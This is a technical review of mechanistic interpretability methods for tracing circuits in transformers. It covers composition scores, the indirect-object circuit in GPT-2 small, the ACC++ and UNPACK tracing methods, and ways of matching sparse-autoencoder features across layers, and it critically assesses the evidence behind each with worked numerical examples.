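Each component reads its input along one direction, v, multiplies the result by a gain, s, and writes along one direction, u. The v's are perpendicular to each other, and so are the u's. A head's output-value matrix in GPT-2 small has 64 such components.

For component k of a writer, the composition score with a reader R simplifies to

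C_k = ‖R u_k‖ / ‖R‖.

A component's gain cancels out of its score, so a component with a small gain can score as high as one with a large gain. The whole writer's squared score is a weighted average of the squared component scores, C² = Σ q_k C_k², where q_k is component k's share of the writer's total squared gain. If the component that carries the link has a small share, the writer's score can be low even when that component's score is high.

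Suppose the stream has ten dimensions, so the chance level of C² is 0.1. The reader has a gain of 2 on axis 1, a gain of 1 on each of axes 2 to 5, and zero gain on the other axes, so its squared gains add up to 8. Writer A writes along axis 1 with a gain of 1 and along axis 6 with a gain of 3. Writer B writes along axes 2 and 7, each with a gain of 1. A's component on axis 1 has a squared score of 4/8 = 0.5, or five times chance. But that component has only a tenth of A's squared gain, and the rest is on axis 6, where the reader has zero gain, so A's overall C² is 0.05. B's component on axis 2 has a squared score of only 1/8, but it has half of B's squared gain, so B's overall C² is 0.0625. Both whole-matrix scores are below chance, and B's is higher than A's even though A's best component scores four times as high as B's.

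Splitting also makes flukes more likely. Even if 64 scores are random draws from a normal distribution, the highest will typically be about 2.3 standard deviations above the mean.

### The circuit for the Mary-and-John sentences

Researchers call the Mary-and-John task indirect object identification because the right answer, "Mary", is the sentence's indirect object. To produce it, the model has to detect that "John" occurs twice and then avoid outputting that name. The circuit that Wang and colleagues traced for this task is the usual test case for these methods.

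Duplicate-token heads attend from the second "John" to the first and write a signal that the name has occurred before. Induction heads write a similar signal at the same position, using the output of previous-token heads, which they read through their keys. At the final "to", four inhibition heads attend to the second "John" and copy this signal through their values. The name movers, also at "to", read the inhibition heads' output through their queries. This reduces their attention to "John", so they attend to "Mary" and copy that name to the output.

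Researchers write 7.9 for head 9 of layer 7, and Merullo and colleagues write 7.9.6 for component 6 of that head, counting from 0. The inhibition heads are 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10. Merullo and colleagues scored each inhibition head's components against the query-key matrix of name mover 9.9, and in every head one component scored much higher than the others. Component 8.6.2, for example, scored five standard deviations above the average for its head. Two components of duplicate-token head 3.0 stood out similarly in its connection to the inhibition heads' values.

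On the key route, by contrast, no component stood out in the link from previous-token head 4.11 to induction head 5.5. But in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, Wang applied Elhage and colleagues' whole-matrix score to the same model, and 4.11 ranked first among the heads that write to the induction heads' keys. This may be because a previous-token head has to convey which of about 50,000 tokens came before, which may take many directions, while an inhibition head only has to convey which of two names to avoid. If so, a screen needs decomposed scores to find links that use few directions and whole-matrix scores to find links that use many.

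Merullo and colleagues started from component 7.9.6 and looked for earlier heads that write to it and later heads that read from it, to see how much of the circuit they could recover. They describe the result as almost the full circuit. Their evidence is a plot in which the known heads stand out by eye. They don't count hits and misses, so they report neither precision nor recall. They also started the search from a component in a head that earlier causal work had already identified.

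### Intervening on the channels

Merullo and colleagues define an inhibition score as the attention that head 9.9 gives to the correct name minus the attention it gives to the first mention of the wrong one. Removing the top-scoring component of a single inhibition head generally lowered this score by 7–14%, though removing the one in head 7.3 had little effect. They also tested keeping only one component in each inhibition head. The inhibition score fell from 0.7 to 0.3 when they kept the top-scoring components, and to 0.04 when they kept those with the largest gains. A head's strongest output direction is therefore a poor guide to what the next head uses, and the link score is a much better one.

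They also replaced the entire output of head 8.10 with a multiple of the direction that 8.10.1 writes. A positive multiple reduced head 9.9's attention to one of the two name positions, and a negative multiple reduced its attention to the other. This happened whichever name was repeated, so the channel carries a position rather than a name.

Merullo and colleagues tested how the inhibition channels affect the model's answers by swapping the channels' contents between nearly identical prompts. The logit gap between the two names fell by 97.5%, and the answer switched on 35% of prompts. On the same measures, a baseline from earlier work by Makelov and colleagues gave −8% and 0%, while a direction optimised for this task gave 111.5% and 45.1%. The channels found from weights therefore come close to the optimised direction, at least on the average gap.

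The same channels also matter in a task where the prompt lists several objects, then repeats all but one, and the model has to name the missing one. When the list had three objects, setting three inhibition components according to the correct object's position raised accuracy from 64% to 86%. The researchers used the right answer to choose the setting, so the experiment shows that the channels can control the model's choice, but it doesn't show that the model could find the right setting itself.

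Merullo and colleagues could not tell from the weights alone what a channel is for, and had to run the model on text to learn even a little about this. Of all the heads before layer 9, head 8.3 has the component with the strongest link to 9.9, but removing that component lowered the inhibition score by less than 0.01, so the top-ranked link is a false positive for this task. The link may matter in other tasks. After "I am reading the", for example, head 8.3 gives about 35% of its attention to an earlier noun that fits the verb, such as "book", and about 5% to one that doesn't. Adding a large negative multiple of its component's output raised 9.9's attention to the token that 8.3 was attending to, but only from 9% to 12% on average and not in every example.

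### Selecting channels on a given prompt

A prompt uses only some of the channels that the weights permit. When 9.9 attends from "to" to "Mary", the attention score between them is a sum over the components of the head's query-key matrix:

x_iᵀ QK x_j = Σ s_k (u_k · x_i)(v_k · x_j).

Here x_i is the stream at "to" and x_j is the stream at "Mary". A term is large only when both tokens have substantial components along the paired directions u_k and v_k, and usually a few terms account for most of the score. *Sparse Attention Decomposition Applied to Circuit Tracing* (2024) uses these few terms to find the heads that influence 9.9. Comparing 9.9's input directly with every earlier head's output gives many heads high scores, and the known circuit is not visible. Using only the important terms makes 8.6 stand out and also highlights 7.3 and 7.9. All three are inhibition heads.

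*Pinpointing Attention-Causal Communication in Language Models* (Franco and Crovella, 2025) develops this idea into a tracing method called attention-causal communication (ACC). The method searches for the smallest set of earlier components and the smallest subspace such that the head would not have attended to the token without what those components wrote to that subspace. The softmax function, which converts scores into attention weights, makes this difficult because each token's weight depends on the scores of all tokens. The method therefore uses a linear substitute, described in the poster *Why do attention heads attend where they do?*, which is the token's score minus the average score of the other tokens.

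ACC's linear measure can give credit to components that hardly affect attention. Suppose a head's attention scores for three tokens are 4, 4 and −6, so the first two tokens each get about half of its attention. An earlier component contributed 2, 2 and −4 to these scores. Without it, the scores would be 2, 2 and −2, and the first token would still get 49.5% of the attention. But the linear measure for that token would fall from 5 to 2, so ACC would treat the component as important.

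Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, corrected this in a successor, ACC++, which works with the actual attention weight:

1. Choose a head and a pair of tokens, such as 9.9 attending from "to" to "Mary".
2. Write the stream at "to" as the sum of all earlier components' outputs.
3. Project each output onto each of the head's 64 query directions. Every combination of component and direction is a candidate signal, which gives more than 7,500 candidates for 9.9.
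4. Rank the candidates with integrated gradients, which averages each candidate's effect on the attention weight as all the scores grow from zero to their actual values. Then remove candidates from the top of the list until the weight falls below a threshold.

The removed candidates become the links into the head. ACC++ repeats the search on the key side, where it removes a candidate from every token the head could attend to, to account for the competition between tokens. The trace starts at components that directly affect the answer's logit and works backward through each head it finds. It requires only one run of the model and no second prompt.

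The threshold is k/n, where n is the number of tokens available and k is between 1.5 and 2.5. With k = 2.5 and 15 tokens, the threshold is 0.167, while evenly spread attention would give each token a weight of 0.067. Franco and colleagues chose this range of k based on a bend in the distribution of attention weights. A lower k gives a larger circuit, so the circuit's size depends partly on the researcher's choice of k.

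The table compares the average number of links per prompt for ACC and ACC++ on three tasks: the Mary-and-John sentences, the greater-than task, and a task in which the model must choose a pronoun that fits a name.

| Task | Model | ACC | ACC++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary and John | GPT-2 small | 639 | 154 |
| Mary and John | Pythia-160M | 354 | 147 |
| Mary and John | Gemma-2 2B | 7,086 | 215 |
| Pronoun | GPT-2 small | 263 | 28 |
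| Pronoun | Pythia-160M | 132 | 52 |
| Pronoun | Gemma-2 2B | 806 | 7 |
| Greater-than | GPT-2 small | 594 | 81 |
| Greater-than | Pythia-160M | 177 | 88 |

The reduction ranges from a factor of 2 to more than 100, and most of the remaining signals use a single direction. Franco and colleagues report that precision and recall against reference circuits stay close to those of ACC. They also found that removing the signals during the Mary-and-John task changed performance substantially, while removing random signals had much weaker effects. The stream vectors before and after the intervention had a cosine of about 0.99, which makes it less likely that the damage came from pushing the model into an abnormal state.

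Franco and colleagues traced each prompt separately, using 15 sentence templates with the two names in either order. In GPT-2 small, the circuits fell into two clusters by which name came first, a difference that averaging over prompts would hide. Head 9.9 appears in both clusters, but the signals it receives at the same token have negative cosine similarity between the clusters. This fits the earlier finding that 8.10.1 indicates a position. In Pythia-160M, the circuits clustered by wording instead. In mGPT, a multilingual model, they clustered first by name order and then by language, although the languages shared many components.

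ACC++ cannot trace a path through an MLP. It can show that an MLP wrote a signal that a head used, but not which earlier component caused the MLP to write it. It also explains only why a head attends to a token, so it does not trace the value route, which determines what the head copies.

### Listing whole paths from one run

*Every Component is a Lookup* (Chen, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) presents a method called UNPACK. It starts with each component's direct contribution to the answer's logit and passes this backward as credit through both heads and MLPs until it reaches the input tokens.

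At a head, UNPACK divides the credit among the tokens that the head attended to, according to how much each contributed to the head's output. It then splits each token's credit equally between the key, query and value routes, and divides each part among the earlier components that supplied that route. At an MLP, it divides the credit among the neurons and then among the components that contributed to each neuron's input. Each step moves to an earlier component, so every completed path ends at a token embedding. The final list gives each path a positive or negative score and labels each step into a head as key, query or value.

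Signed contributions cause trouble when they nearly cancel. If two components contribute 5 and −4 to a total of 1, a simple division would give them 5 and −4 times the available credit, and repeated steps could inflate this enormously. UNPACK therefore divides each contribution r_i by

max(|Σ r_i|, 0.8 Σ |r_i|),

and keeps the sign of the total. In the example, the denominator becomes 0.8 × 9 = 7.2, and the shares are 0.69 and −0.56. They add up to only 0.14, so 86% of the credit disappears. This limit takes effect whenever contributions of the minority sign exceed 10% of the total absolute size. A path's magnitude is therefore not the amount that the path adds to the logit.

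To keep the list manageable, UNPACK drops any branch whose absolute credit falls below a threshold, which Chen and colleagues give as 10⁻⁴ in the main text and 10⁻³ in an appendix. It also stores at most 2,000 paths per starting component. The threshold applies to the credit accumulated along a path, so a path with one weak link can survive if its other links are strong. But the equal three-way split at each head makes long paths more likely to be dropped. A path through four heads, like the longest chain in the Mary-and-John circuit, loses a factor of 3⁴ = 81 from the splits alone. Many small paths could also matter together even though each falls below the threshold.

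For one prompt, the strongest path into the value of inhibition head 8.6 runs from the second mention of the repeated name through the first MLP. The next two paths go through induction heads 5.5 and 6.9, as expected from the known circuit.

Chen and colleagues tested six variants of the method on 100 such prompts. The best variant gave the most credit to the correct name on 97% of them, but the other five did so on only 1–64%, and the researchers chose the best one using the same prompts. The three variants that follow all three routes ranked the correct name above both mentions of the wrong one on at least 99% of prompts, so this result depends less on the choice of variant.

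They then traced backward from individual heads to see whether the known links appeared. The table gives the share of traces that included a head with the expected role among the top 100 upstream components, and the median rank of the first such head.

| Link | Route | Found | Median rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibition head to name mover | Query | 100% | 1 |
| Duplicate-token head to inhibition head | Value | 95% | 1 |
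| Induction head to inhibition head | Value | 96% | 2 |
| Previous-token head to induction head | Key | 98% | 3 |

The ranks are better evidence than the percentages, because the top 100 is a generous limit when induction head 5.5 has only 60 heads before it. These rankings cover only the expected route and leave out MLPs and layer 0 heads. When Chen and colleagues combined the routes, the median ranks were still between 2 and 4. But without such filters, MLPs and early heads can build up large scores just because so many paths pass through them. The method also gives the top rank to a link that the circuit's original description does not include, from duplicate-token heads into the queries of induction heads. Without an intervention on that link, it is unclear whether it is a discovery or an error.

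The signs of the credit do capture suppression. When Chen and colleagues traced the wrong answer, "John", its first mention received 22.2% of the positive credit and its second received 7.3%. In comparison sentences with three different names, the name at the later position received 23.9% when traced. The second mention of the repeated name received a smaller share than the first in five Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

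Chen and colleagues intervened only on those Pythia models. They subtracted a component's output from the inputs of all later attention blocks or all later MLPs, and measured how much worse the model predicted ordinary text. Within a layer, the rank correlation between a component's score and the drop in prediction quality averaged 0.72–0.86 for attention and 0.86–0.96 for MLPs, depending on the model. These correlations are probably higher than they would be for randomly chosen components, because the researchers picked five components per layer to cover the range of scores. The results support the scores for whole components, but the researchers did not test any of the listed paths.

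### What the methods hold fixed

UNPACK keeps the normalisation from the original run and divides every component's output by the same number. Suppose two perpendicular contributions have lengths 3 and 4, so the stream has length 5, and normalisation divides by that length. The second contribution then has size 4/5 = 0.8 after normalisation. Removing the first would raise it to 4/4 = 1. UNPACK leaves this indirect effect out of the first component's credit. ACC++ makes a similar assumption, because its formulas subtract signals from the head's input and recalculate only the scores and the softmax. This is probably harmless for the small signals in ACC++, but riskier for a component that supplies much of the stream.

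ACC++ recalculates one head's attention weights after each removal, while everything before that head stays fixed. UNPACK leaves all attention weights unchanged and splits key and query credit according to contributions to a single token's score. It would therefore credit a component that raises every token's score by the same amount, which has no effect on attention, while ACC++ would not. The weight edits in *Talking Heads* are the most direct causal tests in this group because the whole model runs again, so later attention and normalisation can change, but they cover only a few components.

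Tracing a single run also misses compensation. For example, other heads copy the name after the three main name movers are removed, but they have not taken over in the intact run. A trace of that run can therefore correctly attribute most of the copying to the name movers and still poorly predict what the model would do without them.

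## Matching sparse-autoencoder features across layers by direction and by joint firing

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) split activations into smaller units than whole heads and also describe the outputs of MLPs, which ACC++ cannot trace through. But researchers usually train a separate SAE for each layer, so feature 500 in one layer has no special relation to feature 500 in the next. Following a path through features therefore requires first finding which features in neighbouring layers correspond. Two ways to do this with little compute are to compare the directions the features write and to compare the inputs on which they fire.

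### One-to-one matching

Balagansky, Maksimov and Gavrilov (2024), in *Mechanistic Permutability*, assumed that neighbouring layers have roughly the same features in a different order. Their method, SAE Match, reorders the features to minimise the total squared distance between matched decoder vectors. For vectors of length one, ‖a − b‖² = 2 − 2 cos θ, so minimising this distance is the same as maximising the sum of the decoder cosines. A standard assignment-problem solver finds the best reordering using only the weights.

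Balagansky and colleagues tested the method on Gemma 2 2B, a 26-layer Google model with published SAEs for every layer. A feature in these SAEs stays at zero until its input exceeds a threshold. Activation vectors get longer from layer to layer, and the thresholds grow with them. The researchers therefore multiplied each feature's decoder vector by its threshold and divided its encoder weights by the same number. This "folding" leaves the SAE's output unchanged but makes the squared distance reflect how strongly each feature typically writes.

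The researchers had a language model judge the matches by comparing written descriptions of the paired features. Almost no pairs in the first layers had the same meaning, and the share rose only after layer 10. One likely cause is that the SAEs differ in how many features are active on an average token. The average is 141 for layer 2, 59 for layer 3, and 125 for layer 4, which leaves many active features without an active partner. From layer 5 to layer 24, the averages stay between 68 and 83. Results improved when the researchers chose SAEs with more similar averages.

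They also skipped a layer by encoding the stream with one layer's SAE, reordering the features, and decoding them with the next layer's SAE. Beyond layer 10, this did little harm to the model's predictions. However, feeding the next layer the earlier SAE's own reconstruction, without any matching, worked equally well in the later layers and better in the early ones. The test therefore mostly shows how little a single layer changes the stream.

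The one-to-one rule can also force bad matches. Suppose feature a₁ has cosines of 0.9 with b₁ and 0.8 with b₂, while a₂ has cosines of 0.85 with b₁ and 0.1 with b₂. Pairing a₁ with b₁ and a₂ with b₂ gives a total of 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0. The other pairing gives 0.8 + 0.85 = 1.65, so the solver matches a₁ with b₂ even though a₁ is more similar to b₁. Balagansky and colleagues acknowledge that some features don't correspond one to one.

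### The nearest decoder direction

Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, dropped the one-to-one rule. Their method, top-1 matching, matches each feature to the feature in the other dictionary with the highest decoder cosine similarity, and several features may share the same match. In the example, both a₁ and a₂ would match b₁. Between layers 14 and 15 of Gemma 2 2B, top-1 matches predicted the later layer's activations better than the permutation did. Folding helped get the scale of the activations right but hardly affected the permutation's matches.

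They match backward, asking where a feature came from. A transformer layer's output R_L is the previous stream R_{L−1} plus the attention output A plus the MLP output M. For a target feature in R_L with decoder direction f, they compute

s^(P) = max over k of f · d_k^(P),

where P is one of the three sources and d_k^(P) is the k-th decoder direction of that source's SAE. All directions have length one. The three scores s^(R), s^(M) and s^(A) suggest one of four origins:

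| Match in previous stream | Match in MLP or attention output | Suggested origin |
|---|---|---|
| High | Low | Carried over from the previous layer |
| High | High | Carried over and processed by the MLP or attention |
| Low | High | Newborn, created in this layer |
| Low | Low | Unexplained by cosine |

The researchers set "high" and "low" separately for each layer. Close matches in direction are unlikely to arise by chance, because a random direction in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional stream would have a best cosine of only about 0.08 with 16,000 others.

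Comparing write directions makes sense within one layer because all three sources add directly to R_L. The scores can show that an MLP feature resembles the target, but not which features in the previous stream caused the MLP to write it, and a complete path through an MLP needs both links.

Laptev and colleagues chain the matches across layers into what they call a flow graph. One graph traces a particle physics feature at layer 24 back to layer 0. In the early layers, it passes through features for survey data and for the causes of study results. At layer 7, the match with the previous stream, a feature for dark matter experiments, has a cosine of only 0.3, while an MLP output feature for datasets and classification has 0.82. At layer 17, the cosines are 0.48 for the stream and 0.79 for an MLP feature about gauge theories. From layer 17 on, the feature descriptions shift from measurement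 towards theory.

Laptev and colleagues classify both as processed features, meaning that the MLP added something to an existing feature. The stream match of 0.3 at layer 7 would fit "newborn" about as well. Elsewhere, when building graphs to promote a theme, they cut the chain wherever s^(R) falls below 0.5. That rule would break this graph at both layers, disconnecting the layer 24 feature from everything before layer 17.

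Small changes can also add up along a chain, so its ends may have nothing in common even if each match is good. A cosine of 0.9 is an angle of about 26°. If four matches in a row each turn by 26° the same way in one plane, the first and last directions are about 103° apart, which is more than perpendicular. If the turns are unrelated, the cosine between the ends will be about 0.9⁴, or 0.66.

A feature may lack a match because of the SAEs rather than the model. SAEs that differ only in their random initialization learn different features (Paulo and Belrose, *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, 2025). Matching every feature to its nearest neighbour, instead of requiring one-to-one pairs, raised the average cosine similarity only slightly, so the one-to-one rule was not the main problem. Some "newborn" and "unexplained" features could therefore be present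 in the previous layer but not learned by its SAE.

### Three tests on Gemma 2 2B

Laptev and colleagues first checked whether features with higher cosine similarity are also more likely to be active together. They took 1,000 texts from four datasets (web pages, children's stories, mathematics and Python code) and sampled five tokens from each text. For each feature active on a token, they recorded which of its three matches were also active there. They then grouped the features by which matches were active and compared the groups' cosine scores in every layer and dataset. As expected, features whose MLP match was active tended to have a higher s^(M), and the same was true for the other sources.

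The researchers measured agreement by the share of comparisons with p < 0.001, which is a poor guide to the size of the differences. For example, one group had only an active MLP match, and another had active MLP and attention matches. The two groups' attention scores differed in 100% of the comparisons, but their scores for the previous stream also differed in 67%, even though neither group had an active match there. In Gemma, the largest group was the one with no active match, which the researchers attribute to sporadic activations or matching errors. They also suspect that they trained their attention SAEs poorly, because attention matches were far more common when they used published SAEs for a Llama model.

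The second test was an intervention on 13,106 features, drawn from five sampled tokens in each of 35 web texts, with up to 25 active features per token in each of layers 6, 12 and 18. For each feature with an active match, the test subtracted the match's contribution from the residual stream, the MLP output or the attention output at that token, and counted a success if the feature turned off. Removing the top match succeeded much more often than removing a random pick from the five nearest. For features with a single MLP or attention source, removing all five nearest did about as well as removing the top match.

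This supports the ranking of the nearest candidates, but simple arithmetic could produce much of the effect. Suppose a target feature has an input of 12 and a threshold of 5. Its input includes 0.9 times the activation of its nearest match and 0.4 times the activation of a more distant one, and both activations are 10. Removing the nearest match lowers the input to 3, so the target turns off. Removing the other lowers it to 8, so the target stays on. The test would give this result even if no attention head or MLP used either feature. Removing active features with low cosines would have been a useful control, because it could have shown how many causal links the screen misses.

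Laptev and colleagues found some evidence of such misses. When a target had active matches in both the previous stream and the MLP output, removing the stream match often turned off the MLP match too. That suggests a link from the stream into the MLP, which the cosines do not measure. In most of these cases, turning off the target required removing all its matches, and even that often left it active. The researchers take this as a sign of causal links that their method overlooks.

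In the third test, they used flow graphs to steer the model's text. To suppress scientific concepts, they chose ten features related to physics, built flow graphs from them, and weakened the features in these graphs. The model then continued a sentence about the biggest problem in theoretical physics, and a language model scored each continuation for coherence and relevance to the theme. Weakening features across many layers worked better than weakening only the initial ten, and the results depended less on the strength of the intervention. When they promoted themes such as weddings or religion, acting on many layers usually made the theme stronger but the text less coherent.

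It is hard to attribute this to the links, because the multi-layer method changes more features in more places and the researchers also chose some of the features by reading their descriptions. A fairer comparison would use the same number of features on the same theme, but ones the graph does not connect. One anecdote supports the graphs. Earlier work found that strongly activating a feature for London produced text about fashion, which the feature's description doesn't mention. The London feature's flow graph passes through fashion-related features in earlier layers.

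### Linking features by when they fire

Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, linked features in neighbouring layers of GPT-2 small by their activity on 10 million tokens. They used four measures. Pearson correlation compares the activation strengths of the two features. The other three only count when each feature is "on", which they define as at least 20% of its maximum activation:

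- Jaccard similarity is the number of tokens on which both features are on, divided by the number on which at least one is.
- Sufficiency is the share of the upstream feature's tokens on which the downstream feature is also on.
- Necessity is the share of the downstream feature's tokens on which the upstream feature is also on.

Suppose an upstream feature is on for 100 tokens and a downstream feature for 40, and both are on for 38 of them. Sufficiency is 38/100 = 0.38, necessity is 38/40 = 0.95, and Jaccard similarity is 38/102, or about 0.37. We would expect this pattern if a general feature, say for the word "evidence", feeds a more specialised one for evidence in court. Decoder cosine similarity can't show the difference between sufficiency and necessity because it has the same value whichever feature comes first. However, an upstream feature that is on for 95% of all tokens will also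 have a necessity of about 0.95 for any unrelated downstream feature.

These measures take far more computation than cosine similarity. Each of the 12 SAEs has 24,576 features, so there are about 6.6 billion feature pairs across the 11 pairs of neighbouring layers. Storing the four measures takes about 100 GB. The 10 million tokens produce about 3 trillion feature activations, too many to store, so Balcells and colleagues updated running totals batch by batch.

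Features also fire rarely. Between layers 4 and 5, 86% of pairs fired together on at most ten tokens, so their scores are based on very little data. Using 100 million tokens instead changed the correlations by an average of 0.00019. But most correlations are close to zero, so this average is weak evidence about the rare pairs that a screen might keep.

Some links are very strong, such as those that connect a feature for words like "panic" from layer 0 through layer 5, each with a correlation of at least 0.96. Balcells and colleagues judged sample pairs of features by their descriptions and then set a correlation of 0.95 as the threshold for calling two features the same. At that threshold, more than half of the features in each layer have no counterpart in the layer before or none in the layer after, and this share reaches 80% in the later layers. Laptev and colleagues found the opposite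 trend in Gemma, where later layers carried over more of their features and created fewer new ones. The two groups used different models, SAEs and thresholds, so it is unclear which of these explains the difference.

Balcells and colleagues also looked for logic gates. For example, they describe a feature for mentions of Estonia as an approximate AND of two upstream features, one for Baltic places and one for a mixture of names including Estonia. Each upstream feature has a necessity of at least 0.999, which means it is nearly always on when the Estonia feature is. A real AND gate would also turn on whenever both inputs are on, and the necessity scores do not test that. All three features could be responding to the same word.

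The researchers had tried decoder cosine similarity but dropped it after unpromising early results. They also objected that the residual stream might organise its directions differently in later layers, and that cosine similarity ignores the data passing through the model. To check their own measures, they sampled pairs evenly across the range of scores, turned off the upstream feature, and measured the change in the downstream one. Pairs with higher scores had larger effects on average, but the relationship was weak, and weakest for Jaccard similarity. Some links may have looked inactive because a second upstream feature kept the downstream one on.

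Joint firing requires the two features to be active on exactly the same tokens. Cao, Do and Thai (2026) relax this condition in *Semantic Optimal Transport for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Matching and Circuit Compression*. They represent each feature by the model's activation vectors on the tokens that activate the feature most strongly, and weight each vector by how strongly the feature is active on that token. They then measure how far one weighted set of vectors must be moved to match the other. To compare features from two layers, they take both sets of vectors from the same layer.

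Suppose the vectors are single numbers. One feature fires equally on two tokens at 0 and 1, and another fires equally on two different tokens at 0.1 and 1.1. The features never fire together, so a co-activation measure detects no relationship, but the distance between them is only 0.1. Cao and colleagues argue that decoder matching works well only between consecutive layers, because decoders trained on very different activations are not comparable. They report that their method matches features better than decoder cosine similarity does, both between neighbouring layers and between layers further apart. However, the method finds features with similar meanings, and neither feature in a matched pair necessarily influences the other.

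### When direction and firing disagree

*When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) proves that, for two SAEs trained at the same point in a model, decoder cosine and co-activation can take any combination of extreme values, even with perfect reconstruction of the activations. For example, if one feature writes a direction only on weekdays and another writes the same direction only at weekends, their cosine is 1 and their co-activation is 0. Two features that write perpendicular directions but always fire together with proportional strengths have a cosine of 0 and a co-activation of 1.

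They then asked how similar the effects of removing each feature would be. If everything after that point in the model is linear, the similarity of the two effects is exactly

co-activation × cosine between the two directions after the later layers have transformed them.

Co-activation here compares the two features' activation strengths across all inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. If it is 0.4 and the transformed cosine is 0.9, the similarity of the effects is 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.36, and it cannot exceed 0.4 for any pair of directions. The formula doesn't use the original decoder cosine, so two perpendicular directions can have identical effects if the later layers map them to the same output. For a real, nonlinear model, the formula is an approximation that works best for small changes.

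*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) tested the same question in two image models, DINOv2 and SigLIP. Li trained several SAEs on the same layer from different random starting points, matched their features one to one by decoder cosine, and removed each feature and its match in separate runs. A match passed if the two resulting changes in the model's output differed by at most half the size of the first change. Depending on the model, layer and dictionary size, 12% to 70% of matches passed. None passed when Li shuffled the matches.

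Li also tried to predict which matches would pass without running the later layers. One rule used only weights, and required a decoder cosine of at least 0.96 and an encoder cosine of at least 0.71. Another compared what the two features actually add to the layer, using the error

1 + r² − 2rcρ.

Here c is the decoder cosine, ρ is the cosine between the two features' activations across tokens, and r is the ratio of their overall activation strengths. The rule predicts a pass if the error is at most 0.25. With r = 1, c = 0.96 and ρ = 0.9, the error is 2 − 1.728 = 0.272, so two features that point almost the same way can fail because they fire slightly differently. The weights-only rule was wrong for up to 3.4% of matches and the second rule for up to 1.3%. Li added the second rule after seeing the main results, but it also made fewer errors on a new sample of features.

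Both pieces of work test whether two features could replace each other, which is different from testing whether one causes the other. The results apply most directly when a feature is supposed to persist from layer to layer. For a newborn feature, the question is whether the MLP's output turns it on.

### An atlas of feature transitions

Droste, Adriano and colleagues (2026) tested decoder cosine against ablations on a large scale in *Where Decoder Cosine Similarity Fails for SAE Feature Flow Discovery*. They looked at triples of features in Pythia-160M, each consisting of a state feature s in the stream after layer 7, an update feature u in the output of layer 8's MLP, and a target feature t in the stream after layer 8. They hypothesized that the state and the update often produce the target together, so looking at one pair at a time would miss the connection.

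Each of their three SAEs has 33,024 features, which allows about 36 trillion triples. The researchers reduced these to a list they could test:

1. They ran the model on 20 million tokens and kept only the 64 most active features per token in each SAE.
2. They measured how much the MLP changed each target by encoding the stream with and without the MLP's output.
3. For each token, they ranked the triples by the absolute value of the state's activation times the update's activation times the change in the target, and kept the strongest. They then removed triples that occurred together too rarely.

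This reduced 199,004,232 raw candidates to 262,735. They gave each remaining triple an interaction score,

(E[t | s, u] − E[t | s] − E[t | u] + E[t]) / std(t),

where E[t | s, u] is the target's average activation when both s and u are active, and the other averages work the same way. Suppose the target averages 0.1 overall, 0.5 when the state is active, 1.0 when the update is active and 4.0 when both are. If its standard deviation is 0.8, the score is (4.0 − 0.5 − 1.0 + 0.1)/0.8 = 3.25. A high score means that the target is more active than one would expect from adding the two separate associations.

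For the causal test, Droste and colleagues found tokens on which both the state and the update were active, subtracted the update's contribution from the MLP output, and encoded the stream again. They counted a triple as strong if the target's average activation rose or fell by at least two of its standard deviations. In Pythia they tested all 262,735 triples, without selecting by interaction score, and 38,125 (14.5%) were strong.

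In 88.0% of the strong triples, the target's cosines with the state and with the update were both below 0.7, and in 62.1% both were below 0.4. The table shows how well different cosine thresholds would screen this list. Droste and colleagues do not report how many triples in total have at least one high cosine, so the last two rows give only recall.

| Triples kept | Number kept | Strong triples kept | Precision | Recall |
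|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 262,735 | 38,125 | 14.5% | 100% |
| Update–target cosine ≥ 0.5 | 5,855 | 3,876 | 66.2% | 10.2% |
| Update–target cosine ≥ 0.7 | 3,211 | 2,254 | 70.2% | 5.9% |
| Either cosine ≥ 0.7 | – | 4,575 | – | 12.0% |
| Either cosine ≥ 0.4 | – | 14,448 | – | 37.9% |

A high cosine between update and target is good evidence of an effect. Triples at 0.7 or above are almost five times as likely to be strong as the average triple on the list. A cosine below 0.7 is almost no evidence against an effect, because 13.8% of those triples are strong, compared with 14.5% overall. The 0.7 threshold also looks too strict, since 61% of the 2,644 triples between 0.5 and 0.7 are strong.

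Cosine does better in Gemma-3-4B, a larger model, where Droste and colleagues studied layers 21 and 22. They tested only the 30,000 triples with the highest interaction scores out of 231,198. They found 12,139 strong triples, of which 53.6% had both cosines below 0.7 and 18.9% had both below 0.4. Selecting the 30,000 triples with the highest update–target cosines instead would have included 68.2% of these strong triples, while selecting by state–target cosine would have included only 13.8%.

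The 68.2% isn't comparable with the 5.9% in Pythia, because the Gemma screen keeps 13% of the list while the 0.7 threshold in Pythia keeps 1.2%, and a larger shortlist will generally catch more. The 68.2% also isn't the recall for the whole list, because nobody tested the other 201,198 triples. Selecting for high interaction scores may also tend to exclude the links that cosine finds best. The interaction score is zero if an update turns on the target regardless of the state, and the update and state fire independently.

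### How far the atlas result goes

The Pythia figures are based on a list containing only triples whose features fire together and whose target the MLP changes noticeably. The precision of 70.2% therefore reflects a co-activation screen followed by a cosine screen. Cosine alone would also keep pairs that never fire on the same token, so its precision would be lower. Recall is relative to the same list, so any causal link that the first screen discarded counts as neither a hit nor a miss. Droste and colleagues describe the list as favouring precision over completeness.

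The triples are also far from independent. The ablation removes only the update, so an update that strongly affects a target can produce a strong triple with every state that is often active when the update is. Suppose one update–target pair has a cosine of 0.9 and appears with 10 different states, while another has a cosine of 0.3 and appears with 90. If all 100 triples are strong, a cosine threshold of 0.7 has a recall of 10% over triples but 50% over pairs. Droste and colleagues don't report how many distinct pairs their 38,125 strong triples contain, so the recall over pairs could be much higher or lower than 6%.

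For the same reason, the main test doesn't show that the state matters. A smaller experiment on the 4,096 top-ranked pairs comes closer. The researchers removed the state features and measured the change in the update features. In 91.9% of the pairs, the update fell by at least two standard deviations. This is good evidence that some state features affect what the MLP writes, but without randomly chosen pairs for comparison, it is hard to judge how unusual the top-ranked ones are. The experiment also doesn't test whether a target depends on the state and update together. To test that, one could remove the update once with the state present and once with the state removed, then compare how much the target changes.

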